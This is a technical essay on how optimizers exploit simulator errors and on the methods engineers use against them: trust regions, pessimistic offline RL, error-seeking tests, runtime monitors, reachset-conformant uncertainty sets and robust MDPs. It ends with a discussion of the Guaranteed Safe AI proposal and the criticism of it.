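Contact between solid objects causes a more serious problem, because it can separate nearby states almost instantly. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) illustrates this with a block that lands on one corner. The block tips left or right depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass is, so two blocks that start almost identically can end up on different faces. No finite L covers an abrupt change in outcome, and even if the materials deform slightly, L can be too large for the bound to be useful.

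Asadi and colleagues need only the smaller of the two constants, so a smooth simulator is enough to keep L small. But if the real system jumps, a smooth simulator can't have a small one-step error everywhere, and smoothing it further makes Δ larger. Suppose the real velocity after one step changes abruptly by 2 m/s when the starting position crosses some threshold. A simulator whose prediction changes continuously must be wrong by at least 1 m/s close to the threshold, on at least one side of it.

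Popular simulators make this trade. MuJoCo, widely used in robotics research, treats contact roughly like a damped spring. When Parmar and colleagues dropped a simulated 10-centimetre cube with a stiffness close to MuJoCo's default, it sank about 12 millimetres into the floor. Real objects often deform too little to see.

The same experiment suggests that typical errors are much smaller than the worst case. The exact simulator was run from slightly inaccurate starting states, with errors of around a millimetre or a degree. The mean squared error in the next velocity was 26 times as high for the stiffest contact as for the softest. But over the next 50 steps, the average position error rose only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent of the cube's width. Most tumbles are evidently not close to a tipping point. An optimizer may still choose a tumble that is close to one, if the simulated block happens to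 tip in the desired direction.

A small difference between two runs can stay small through a single clean impact. In *Saltation Matrices*, Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023) explain how to calculate the effect of an impact on such a difference, including the effect of hitting the surface at slightly different times. For a ball that bounces without losing speed, their formula shows that a small height difference d just before the impact becomes a velocity difference of 2gd/u after it, where g is gravitational acceleration and u is the approach speed. At 5 m/s, a height difference of 1 millimetre becomes a velocity difference of about 4 millimetres per second.

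The approach speed is in the denominator, so the sensitivity grows without limit as that speed falls to zero. The speed reaches zero in a grazing contact, such as when a robot's foot only just touches the edge of a step and would miss it on a slightly higher path. The formula doesn't apply to grazing contacts, and Kong and colleagues note that it also fails when two impacts happen at once, as when both feet land together.

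Halm and Posa (2021), in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact*, describe a phone that falls flat and hits the ground at two corners. The phone can pivot about whichever corner hits second, or it could come to rest. The order of the impacts depends on differences too small for a practical simulator to predict, so simulators commonly pick an outcome using a fixed rule. Halm and Posa warn that a planner may unwittingly rely on that outcome. A search could then find a movement that works every time in the simulator but only some of the time on the robot.

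### Friction

Friction alone is less of a problem. The friction force on a block sliding across a flat surface changes abruptly when the block stops, but the equations still have exactly one solution. If two such blocks have slightly different speeds, the difference doesn't grow as they slow down.

A bound on model-form error has no clear meaning when the model's equations have no single exact solution to compare with reality, unless someone adds a rule for choosing one. This can happen when friction can rotate an object into the surface. *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics* (Champneys and Várkonyi, 2016) reviews cases in which the equations for a rigid body with dry friction have no solution, or several. *The Geometry of the Painlevé Paradox* (2021) explains that this happens when the friction coefficient exceeds a critical value, and cites experimental evidence of the paradox in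 a robotic system.

*Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) bounds part of the contact error. It replaces abrupt contact with a smoothed version that an optimizer can handle, and calculates a set that contains the difference between the two. A planner can then allow for every error in that set. Like the a posteriori bounds, this covers only the difference between two models. The theorem also assumes that a force at one contact point has no effect at any other. That is not true of the falling phone, where an impact at one corner drives the other corner into the ground.

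## Can the optimizer be kept where the simulator has been tested?

The guarantees in the previous section require an error bound that holds in every state, and engineers rarely have one. They usually have a validation domain instead. They can keep the optimizer inside that domain, or extend the domain by running new tests wherever the optimizer goes.

### Short steps with a test after each

Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, describe a method for engineering design. It needs a starting design, a fast model, a more accurate source to check it against (a finer model or an experiment), and a radius that limits how far the design can change in one round. Each round has four steps:

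1. Correct the fast model so that its score, and the slope of its score, match the more accurate source at the current design.
2. Search the corrected model for the best design within the radius.
3. Test that design with the more accurate source, and divide the actual gain by the predicted gain.
4. Keep the new design only if it really is better. Shrink the radius if the ratio is below about 0.10, and enlarge it if the ratio is above about 0.75.

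Suppose a team scores each throw of the ball from the first section at one point per metre of distance, minus 4 points per m/s of launch speed to account for the cost of a stronger motor. In the simulator, each extra m/s adds 20 metres, so a search over speeds up to 100 m/s picks 100 m/s. The simulator predicts a score of 1,500 at that speed, but the real score is −100. The highest real score is 61, at 25 m/s.

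The team instead starts at 10 m/s with a radius of 20 m/s. In test throws near 10 m/s, the ball flies 69 metres, and each extra metre per second adds 10 metres. After the team corrects the simulator to match, the simulator predicts that the score rises by 6 points per metre per second. The search moves to 30 m/s, the edge of the radius, where the predicted gain is 120 points. The actual gain is 30 points, a quarter of the prediction, so the team accepts the new speed and keeps the radius.

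In the second round, throws near 30 m/s show that each extra metre per second adds only 3.3 metres, which is less than the penalty for the extra speed. The corrected simulator predicts a gain of 13 points from returning to 10 m/s, but the actual score there is 30 points lower than at 30 m/s. The team stays at 30 m/s and halves the radius.

| Round | Current speed | Radius | Speed tried | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
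|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 120 | 29.9 | 0.25 | Accept, keep radius |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 13.3 | −29.9 | −2.2 | Reject, halve radius |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 6.7 | −0.5 | −0.08 | Reject, halve radius |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.53 | Accept, keep radius |

At 25 m/s the real score has zero slope, so the search stops. The simulator's physics contributes nothing in this example, because the corrected simulator is a straight line tangent to the real curve at the tested speed. A more realistic simulator would stay accurate further from that speed, so the radius could grow. *BISTRO* (2025), a recent method of this type, needs fewer runs of its slower model when the faster one is more informative.

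Alexandrov and colleagues prove that the slope of the real score approaches zero from any starting design. Since the corrected model matches the real score and its slope at the current design, its prediction for a small enough step is nearly exact. The radius therefore can't keep shrinking unless the slope is already near zero. The proof assumes that the real score is smooth and has an upper limit, and that the curvature of the corrected models stays bounded.

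This result concerns only the limit, so it can't be used to predict how many rounds the search will take. The search may also end at a local optimum and miss a much better design elsewhere. If the more accurate source is a finer model, the search converges to an optimum of that model rather than of the real system.

Experimental measurements are noisy. If each measured distance could be wrong by 2 metres, the team could not tell whether the gain of 1.8 points in round 4 was real. Measuring slopes also takes extra tests, although *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) describes a version that interpolates the fast model's error between tested designs and needs no slopes.

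The 1998 paper covers only problems without constraints. Most real designs must satisfy safety limits, and a good ratio for the score doesn't show that the fast model predicts those limits correctly. *Exploring Multi-Fidelity Aeroelastic Tailoring* (2024) reports that efficient methods for handling very large numbers of constraints are still lacking.

### Blocking states where the model is uncertain

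Sometimes engineers cannot run new tests during the search and have only a record of past runs. In offline reinforcement learning, they fit a transition model to that record and train a policy inside it. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) changes the learned model so that a policy gains nothing by leaving the region where engineers trust the model.

A detector first labels each state-action pair "known" if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and reality is guaranteed to be at most α, and "unknown" otherwise. The model is then changed so that every unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, where the policy receives the lowest possible reward forever. The optimizer then looks for the best policy in this pessimistic model.

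If rewards are between −1 and 1 and the model has the right starting states, every policy satisfies

real score ≥ pessimistic score − 2γα/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.0001, the real score can be at most 1.98 points lower than predicted, on a scale from −100 to 100. This bound contains no visit ratio because a policy that enters the unknown region already gets the worst possible score.

The guarantee can cost a lot of performance. Let T be the number of steps before the best real policy first takes an unknown action. If the optimizer finds the best policy in the pessimistic model, that policy scores at most

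4γα/(1 − γ)² + 2/(1 − γ) × (average of γᵀ)

below the best real one. The second term is 1.3 points if T is always 500 and 73 points if T is always 100. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method restricted to the recorded data can do much better.

The theorem assumes a detector with guaranteed accuracy, but that guarantee would require the error bound that engineers lack. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four neural networks on the same data from different starting points, and label a combination unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. MOPO, another 2020 method, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward instead of blocking the state. Its theory also uses the true error, but the practical version uses an estimate.

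Models that share a wrong assumption can agree and still be wrong. Suppose four teams fit the linear drag law to noisy measurements near 5 m/s and get values of k from 4.9c to 5.1c. At 50 m/s their predictions range from 245c to 255c, a spread of only 4 percent, but the real drag is 2,500c. Neural networks are more flexible and usually disagree more outside their data, but they aren't guaranteed to. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement as a good indicator of error only if the models are flexible enough to represent the real system.

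### Can a policy exploit the uncertainty estimate?

A penalized search favours states with high predicted reward and a low penalty. If the penalty is too small in a state where the model is wrong, the search can exploit that error just as it would without a penalty.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested how well several penalties track the true error. They first used recorded data from policies other than the one that produced the training data. They then trained policies in the model without any penalty, picked those whose scores the model overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in the true environment. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the penalty ranks the errors in exactly the right order.

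| Penalty | HalfCheetah, recorded data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, recorded data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Used in MOReL | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All three penalties became much less reliable in the states that exploiting policies reached for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but not for Hopper, a one-legged robot. These policies were trained without a penalty. The correlations could be lower in the states reached by a policy trained against one, because that training rewards exploiting errors in the penalty.

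### Current results and the cost of caution

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compare many such methods on 12 data sets from simulated walking and running robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO averages 70.3, and VIPO, the best of the conservative methods, averages 83.6. Their own method, NEUBAY, uses no penalty and averages 80.1. NEUBAY trains one policy to do well on average across 100 learned models and to adapt to the system it is run on. It does much worse on a set of maze tasks, scoring 28.8 against 64.9 for the best conservative model-based method.

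NEUBAY still limits where the policy can go by ending a simulated run as soon as the models' predictions disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar cutoff when adjusting an existing policy. In its test on a simulated arm, removing the cutoff made the adjusted policy worse than the original.

When Ni and colleagues added a small penalty to NEUBAY, its average score on the 12 data sets hardly changed, but the largest penalty they tried reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect varied widely between data sets, and on one Hopper data set a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. An engineer would have trouble choosing the right penalty. Ni and colleagues tuned their method's settings for each data set by running the trained policies in the true environment, which they describe as common practice.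 An engineer can't do that if a bad policy could wreck the machine. The "true environment" in these benchmarks is also a physics simulator, so the scores don't show how the methods cope with physics that it omits.

These methods can fail for reasons other than model error. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave penalty-based methods the true dynamics in place of a learned model, and they still failed in most environments. A likely cause, described by Ni and colleagues, is that short simulated runs rely heavily on an estimate of the score after the run ends, and training can push that estimate far too high.

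Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal D with different penalty weights. With weights of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high simulated rewards, but in tests the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. With weights of 2 or more, it often just stood still. A weight of 1 worked. They also trained a policy on about an hour of data from the physical robot and ran it on the hardware.

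### Sending the tests to the model's errors

A penalty keeps a policy out of all untested states, including many where the simulator is accurate. New tests can make those states available to the policy. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe this approach for the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without constant correction. The robot drives with the current policy, a computer retrains the model on the new data and uses it to improve the policy, and the cycle repeats. After 11 minutes of driving, the policy raced substantially better than a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model.

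This loop collects data where the current policy goes, which may not be where the next policy will find an error to exploit. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore train a second policy whose reward at each step is the simulator's error. It runs in the real system and looks for paths along which large errors add up. Each round has three parts:

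1. A neural network called a critic learns to tell real next states from simulated ones, which gives an estimate of the error in each state.
2. The simulator learns to reduce the differences that the critic found.
3. The error-seeking policy collects new data where the critic's estimate is high.

Dann and colleagues prove that, for every policy,

|real score − simulated score| ≤ γL × (largest total error any policy can accumulate)

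The one-step error here is the Wasserstein distance, which is discounted and summed over the run. L is a Lipschitz constant for the future score. The proof adds up the one-step errors along the real path, as in the proof of the simulation lemma.

The error-seeking policy may miss a region of large error, which would make the computed bound too low. The search for the error diameter in McDiarmid's inequality has the same problem. The critic also measures error in the whole next state, so it can direct tests toward errors that don't affect the score.

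Dann and colleagues first tried the method on a point that moves across a plane and must pass through a narrow gap in a wall while a strong wind pushes it downward. The initial data came from a random policy and included too little data from the gap for the simulator to learn the wind. The critic identified the wall and the windy area, the next rounds concentrated on the wind in front of the gap, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

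They then used five control benchmarks whose initial data contained few difficult states, such as contacts with the ground. In those states, the new method had a lower error than ordinary training, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Its average error was also lower in four of the five benchmarks. In the fifth, a pendulum, its average error was higher (0.076 versus 0.055), although its error in the difficult states was lower (0.081 versus 0.178). However, ordinary training used only the initial data, while the new method could request more, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the critic and how much from having more data on difficult states.

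In another experiment, Dann and colleagues gave both methods a million steps in the true environment, then trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible score in the true environment on all four tasks. The comparison method collected its data with a reward-seeking policy, and policies trained in its simulators failed on three of the four.

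A physical robot running 50 steps a second would need more than five hours to take a million steps. The policy would seek out the situations the simulator predicts least accurately, which could make the robot fall repeatedly. Nobody could run such an experiment on a reactor accident. The five benchmarks also allowed tests to start from any state, which is rarely possible with a real machine.

### When does the loop end?

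After a team corrects one error, the optimizer can exploit another. In the example of 1,000 equally good brake designs from the section on optimizers, the predicted stopping distances have independent errors of typically 0.2 metres. A team builds the design with the shortest predicted distance, replaces the prediction with the measured distance, and searches again. The team stops when the best design on the list is one it has already measured.

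With a finite list and exact measurements, this loop must end. But about half the designs look better than they are, and each comes to the top in turn, so the team will build about 500 before it stops. If it stops once a measured distance is within 0.2 metres of the prediction, it will build about 160.

A continuous range of designs requires the additional assumption that the simulator's error changes by at most L per unit of distance between designs. Suppose the team corrects each prediction by the error at the nearest tested design. A corrected prediction can then be wrong by more than ε only if the design is further than ε/L from every earlier test. For a single input with a range of width W, at most WL/ε + 1 tests can find an error that large, which is 11 tests if WL/ε = 10. With ten such inputs, and distance measured by the input that differs most, the limit is 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion.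 The loop is guaranteed to end, but it may require an impractical number of tests. If the assumed L is too small, the limit is invalid.

Dann and colleagues' theorem on repeated rounds shows that the average simulator and the average choice of tests approach an equilibrium if both sides learn almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. The theorem gives no stopping point, and nobody has shown that neural networks trained in the usual way meet its condition.

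The error at that equilibrium may still be large if the simulator has the wrong form. With the linear drag law, the worst-case error up to 50 m/s is smallest when k is about 41c, and even then the drag is wrong by as much as 429c. More testing can't reduce this error, so someone has to change the law.

The team can also use a final test to decide when to stop, instead of waiting until the search finds no more errors. They freeze the policy and run it on the real system under fresh, randomly drawn starting conditions. The bound for random tests applies because the optimizer can no longer adjust the policy to the results. If 459 runs produce no failures, the team can say with 99 percent confidence that the policy fails less than 1 percent of the time.

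If the policy fails, the team can repair and retest it, but each new attempt raises the chance that a bad policy passes by luck. To keep the total chance below 1 percent, the team can allow 0.5 percent for the first attempt and 0.25 percent for the second, halving the allowance each time. The first attempt then requires 528 runs without a failure, the second 597, and each later one about 69 more than the last. The result holds after any number of repairs, but only for the distribution of starting conditions used in the test.

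### Monitoring the machine in operation

Conditions can also change after testing ends. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that an autonomous vehicle has to keep checking whether the assumptions behind its validation, such as those about visibility and road conditions, still hold. A simple monitor compares the simulator's prediction with sensor measurements. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the monitor switches to a fallback controller, such as one that brakes to a stop.

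The monitor can easily miss a small error that persists. In the first section, a craft drifts at 5 m/s towards a wall 110 metres away, and the simulator wrongly predicts that it will stop in time. Suppose the monitor predicts the speed 0.1 seconds ahead from each new measurement, and raises an alarm if the measured speed differs from the prediction by 0.01 m/s or more. Over each step, the two drag laws give speeds that differ by at most 0.0063 m/s, so the craft hits the wall without triggering an alarm.

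A second monitor makes a single prediction at the start and compares the craft's speed with that prediction throughout. With a threshold of 0.1 m/s, ten times as high, it raises an alarm after 4.8 seconds, when the wall is still 88 metres away. A thruster that slows the craft by 0.2 m/s each second can then stop it within 41 metres.

Lower thresholds detect errors sooner but cause more false alarms, and a machine that keeps switching to its fallback is safe but does little useful work. If the sensor noise is normally distributed and independent between readings, a threshold of three standard deviations at 50 readings a second gives a false alarm about every 7 seconds, while a threshold of five gives one about every 10 hours.

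The fallback can guarantee safety only if it takes over while the machine is still in a recoverable state. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, and a detection delay of half a second adds another 10. The cause of the alarm can also weaken the fallback. If the monitor reacted to an icy road on which the car can brake at only 2 m/s², the car needs 110 metres, including the delay. Engineers therefore have to show that the fallback works under the real dynamics, including those the simulator got wrong.

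Some actions can't be undone by switching to a fallback, so they have to be checked beforehand. A monitor might detect the wrong drag law within a metre of the ball's release, but the ball is already in the air. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a learned filter, Dyna-SAuR, which replaces a proposed action with the closest one that the model predicts will avoid both failures and states where its predictions are uncertain. It reduced failures during training about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures, but it has no rigorous guarantee. It blocks a dangerous action only if the model predicts the danger or reports high uncertainty, and a model with the wrong drag law, fitted near 5 m/s, might do neither.

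## Can the simulator be widened to a set of models that contains reality?

A filter that relies on one model can miss any danger that the model gets wrong. Engineers can instead use an uncertainty set, a set of models assumed to contain the true one, and approve a policy only if it is safe under every member. If the set contains the true model, the policy is safe in reality, regardless of how the optimizer found it or how rarely the tests visited the states it reaches.

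The craft from the first section drifts at 5 m/s towards a wall and hits it, although the linear drag law predicts a safe stop. Suppose the engineers assume only that still air can't speed the craft up. Their set then contains every law under which drag is zero or more. In the worst case there is no drag, and a thruster that slows the craft by 0.2 m/s each second needs 5²/(2 × 0.2) = 62.5 metres to stop it. A controller that fires the thruster at least 62.5 metres from the wall is therefore safe under the linear law, the quadratic law and every other law in the set.

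This safety reduces performance somewhat, since the thruster would need only about 41 metres under the real drag law. The same set is useless to someone who wants a long throw, because it includes laws under which the ball stops almost at once. A set has to be wide enough to contain reality but narrow enough for a useful policy to pass.

### Limits from physical law

Turbulent air swirls on scales too small for most engineering simulations to compute, so engineers usually solve equations for the average flow. Averaging introduces new unknowns, the Reynolds stresses. If u₁ and u₂ are the velocity fluctuations in two directions, the Reynolds stress R₁₂ is the average of u₁u₂. A turbulence model estimates these stresses from the average flow. Common models assume the stresses line up with the directions in which the average flow stretches and compresses the air. According to *Quantification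 of Reynolds-averaged-Navier-Stokes model form uncertainty in transitional boundary layer* (2022), this assumption is false in most practical circumstances, especially in complex flows such as those that separate from a surface and reattach.

Some values of the stresses are impossible in any flow, because the average of a squared fluctuation can't be negative in any direction. Stresses that meet this condition are called realizable. The condition also limits the other stresses. Let k be the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per unit of mass, which is half the average of u₁² + u₂² + u₃². Since (|u₁| − |u₂|)² is never negative, |u₁u₂| is at most (u₁² + u₂²)/2, so R₁₂ must lie between −k and k. *Quantifying structural uncertainty in the BHR model for variable-density flows* (2019) gives the corresponding limits for all the stresses.

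Emory and colleagues pioneered the use of such limits to explore errors in turbulence models, according to the review *Quantification of Model Uncertainty in RANS Simulations* (2018). Iaccarino, Mishra and Ghili extended the approach in *Eigenspace perturbations for uncertainty estimation of single-point turbulence closures* (2017). They picture the Reynolds stresses at each point as an ellipsoid, where k sets the size, the eigenvalues of the stress matrix set the shape and the eigenvectors set the orientation.

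Every realizable shape corresponds to a point in a triangle. The air fluctuates in a single direction at the first corner, equally in two directions at the second, and equally in all three at the third. The method moves the model's predicted shape to each corner in turn, then rotates the ellipsoid so that turbulence takes either the most or the least possible energy from the average flow. Rotation makes no difference at the third corner, where the ellipsoid is a sphere, so five simulations cover all the combinations. The highest and lowest outputs give the estimated range.

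*Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022) points out that if the turbulence model were the only source of error, all the experimental data should ideally lie inside the range. Iaccarino and colleagues tested this on air flowing over a backward-facing step, where the flow separates at the edge and reattaches downstream. Their reference was a much more detailed simulation that computes the turbulence directly. The range for wall friction contained the reference values at essentially no location when they changed only the ellipsoid's shape, but at most locations when they also changed its orientation.

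The physical limits don't depend on which flows anyone has tested, so they also hold for a strange wing that an optimizer proposes. But the resulting output ranges are only "approximate bounds", as Iaccarino and colleagues call them, because the method still relies on the turbulence model for k and for the equations that describe how turbulence spreads and dies away. If the model predicts k = 1 and the real value is 2, the real R₁₂ could be as large as 2, but the method covers no value above 1.

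Five simulations of extreme cases may also miss the extreme outputs. Suppose an output equals s(1 − s), where s is the position of the stresses between two extremes, from 0 to 1. Simulations at the two extremes both give 0, but the output halfway between them is 0.25. In a real flow, the stresses could also be near one extreme at the front of a wing and near another at the back. A strict bound would have to cover all such combinations.

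The range can also be too wide. Chu and Qian (2025), in *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Uncertainty Quantification in Turbulence Models*, note that physical principles alone give the largest permissible uncertainty, which can lead to overly conservative designs. They trained a small neural network on pairs of ordinary and detailed simulations to correct k, and reduced its error by a factor of 10 to 100 or more in most places. However, they don't report how often the ranges contain the truth. The correction also depends on the two types of flow in their data, over an airfoil and over a row of hills, so it lacks the main advantage of a physical limit, which is that it doesn't depend on data.

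### Limits from recorded data

Engineers can also start with a simulator and add disturbances until it can reproduce everything they have recorded. A model's reachable set at a given time is the set of all outputs it could produce then, given its starting state, its inputs and the permitted disturbances. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable sets contain those of the real system at every time, for every permitted starting state and input. If a conformant model cannot produce a dangerous output, neither can the real system. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) describes reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to a real system.

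Althoff and Dolan introduced the idea in 2012, and Roehm and colleagues formalised it in 2016, according to Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Nobody can record every possible behaviour, so the practical version requires only that the reachable sets contain the recordings. It has three steps:

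1. Take a simulator with fixed equations.
2. Add disturbances of unknown size to those equations.
3. Find the sizes that make the reachable sets as small as possible while they still contain every recorded output.

The last step is usually a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. For the drag law, engineers might allow an error of up to W₁ in the coefficient k and a separate error of up to W₂ in the force. At speed v, the simulated drag of 5cv can then be wrong by up to W₁v + W₂. Suppose they have recorded the real drag, cv², at 4, 5 and 6 m/s. The simulator's errors there have sizes 4c, 0 and 6c, so the program has to satisfy

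4W₁ + W₂ ≥ 4c and 6W₁ + W₂ ≥ 6c

The sum of the permitted errors at the three speeds is 15W₁ + 3W₂. It is smallest at W₁ = c and W₂ = 0, so the coefficient can be anything from 4c to 6c.

This set contains every recording but not the real drag law. At 50 m/s it permits a drag of 200c to 300c, the same range as the embedded correction in the section on measurements, while the real drag is 2,500c. An optimizer can exploit this gap even if it maximises the worst case. With the largest permitted coefficient, 6c, the ball slows by 0.06 m/s per metre. The optimizer would therefore choose a launch speed of 100 m/s and calculate a guaranteed distance of at least 95/0.06 = 1,583 metres before the ball slows to 5 m/s, whereas the real distance is 300 metres.

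Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, bound the chance that a new recording falls outside the set. If the program adjusts d sizes to fit n recordings, the average probability that the set contains a new recording is at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

To see why, suppose the set is fitted to all n + 1 recordings, including the new one. There are at most d recordings whose individual removal would change the solution. The new recording can fall outside the set fitted to the first n only if it is one of these. If each of the n + 1 recordings is equally likely to be the new one, the probability of this is at most d/(n + 1).

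The average is over many possible collections of recordings, but a stronger version of the result applies to most individual collections. With five sizes and 500 recordings of a pendulum, the set contains a new recording with probability at least 95 percent, at a confidence above 99.9999 percent. Raising the 95 percent to 98 takes about 1,160 recordings. In simulated tests where the real pendulum was 5 percent longer than the model assumed, the set's coverage fell below the bound for 99 percent confidence in 5 of 2,400 trials. The theory permits about 24.

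Like other bounds from random tests, both results require the new recording to come from the same source as the old ones, so they don't cover inputs that an optimizer picks.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested the method on real brake hardware. They recorded eight brake applications from 100 km/h on a test bench, each lasting 1.5 seconds, with brakes that were cold, hot, wet or previously corroded. One ordinary model fitted to six of the tests had a mean squared pressure error at least seven times that of any model fitted to a single test. A reachset-conformant model fitted to the same six tests contained all six and the two that were not used for fitting.

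This is encouraging, but the guarantee is weak. The model has six disturbances, so the program adjusts at least six sizes, and with six recordings the average coverage guaranteed by the formula is at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. All eight tests also used the same pressure command. The team acknowledges that a useful guarantee would need many more tests with varied commands.

They also prove that if the model of every part of a machine is reachset-conformant, so is the combined model, even when the parts form a feedback loop. Engineers can therefore fit each part separately. The statistical guarantee carries over only if the tests of each part resemble what that part experiences inside the finished machine. If an optimizer redesigns the controller, the brakes may receive commands unlike any in the recordings. Engineers can then widen the set by a margin based on judgement, but they need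 new measurements to restore the guarantee.

Reachset conformance also doesn't check the order of events. Suppose a pendulum in the model stays still at an angle of either a or −a. Both angles are in the reachable set at every step, so a recording that jumps from a to −a would pass, although the model can't produce it. Reachset conformance is still enough to prove that the pendulum never reaches a dangerous angle. But to prove that it returns to some region within two seconds of leaving it, engineers need trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce each recording as a whole.

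### Limits by assumption

In reinforcement learning, engineers often assume a set directly, for example by including every transition model within some distance of the simulator. They then look for the policy with the best worst case:

maximum over policies π of [minimum over models P in the set of R(π, P)]

Here R(π, P) is the score of policy π under model P. This is called a robust Markov decision process. If the real model is in the set, the chosen policy's real score is at least its worst-case score over the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds that if the engineers build the set from random data and it contains the real model with probability 95 percent, the guarantee holds with probability at least 95 percent. The 95 percent must apply to the whole model, in all states at once, not to each state separately.

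An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how caution can reduce reward. A robot chooses between two levers at every second step. One lever earns a point at the next step and the other earns nothing, but the engineers don't know which is which. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

| What the set contains | Best guaranteed score |
|---|---|
| One model, because the engineers know which lever works | 49.7 |
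| Two models, one for each lever, and the policy can learn | 49.3 |
| The same two models, but the policy can't remember the past | 24.9 |
| Also every mixture, in which the levers work with probabilities p and 1 − p | 24.9 |
| Each lever works or fails independently of the other | 0 |

In the second row, the robot picks a lever at random and then stays with whichever one works, so it loses only half a point on average, at the first attempt. Without memory, it can do no better than keep choosing at random. Learning doesn't help in the fourth row, because the set includes a model in which each lever works half the time. In the last row, the set includes a model in which neither lever ever works, so no policy can guarantee anything.

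The last row matters because sets of that kind are the easiest to compute with. They are called rectangular, which means that the worst outcome for each state and action can be chosen separately. The computer can then find the best worst-case score v(s) from each state s by repeatedly applying

v(s) = maximum over actions a of [minimum over p in the set for (s, a) of the average of (reward + γv(s′))]

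where p gives the probabilities of the next state s′. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a computer can find an optimal policy in polynomial time if the set is convex and rectangular. For general sets, even calculating the worst-case score of a single given policy is NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows, so no efficient method is likely to exist for all cases.

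To make the calculation practical, engineers may therefore have to add models they know are impossible. A model-form error usually affects many states in a related way. If the drag law is too weak at 50 m/s, it is probably also too weak at 51 m/s, but a rectangular set allows the two errors to vary independently. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares a set that treats each state separately with one that keeps some of the relationships between states. The second set gave a less pessimistic estimate of the worst case, and the policies from the two sets did about equally well under the original model.

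### The proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this kind of reasoning to powerful AI systems. The approach needs a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The proof is relative to the world model, as with the robots and vehicles in the first section.

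The world model can be a set of models rather than a single simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to allow for Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can put probabilities on. For human behaviour, they suggest using a set of possible behaviours, with a proof that covers all of them. To be cautious, the model should overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible.

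For example, a world model for a self-driving car might assume only that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 2 m/s, with no theory of what the pedestrian wants. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² takes 4 seconds to stop, and in that time the pedestrian could move 8 metres. The car would have to slow down for anyone within 8 metres of its path, so it couldn't drive at 20 m/s on most city streets. At 5 m/s, it would have to slow down only for people within 2 metres. In either case, the proof holds only if nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who runs.

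### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Critics of the proposal argue that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. They point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification on the design of a computer that helped it land, which covered the computer's internal logic but not the parachute, the Martian atmosphere or the landing itself. Self-driving cars do not come with a proof that they won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

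The critics expect the threats that matter most to be even harder to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need to know what the sequence could do inside a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Some critics also ask what a valid set of human reactions to a persuasive chatbot would look like. Besides the right laws, a model would need accurate data about the starting conditions.

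Supporters answer that a model can be correct without being precise. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be correct even if it can't predict the temperature itself. In the drag example, assuming that still air never speeds the craft up is enough to prove that the thruster will stop it in time. The proof doesn't require the right drag law or a simulation of the air.

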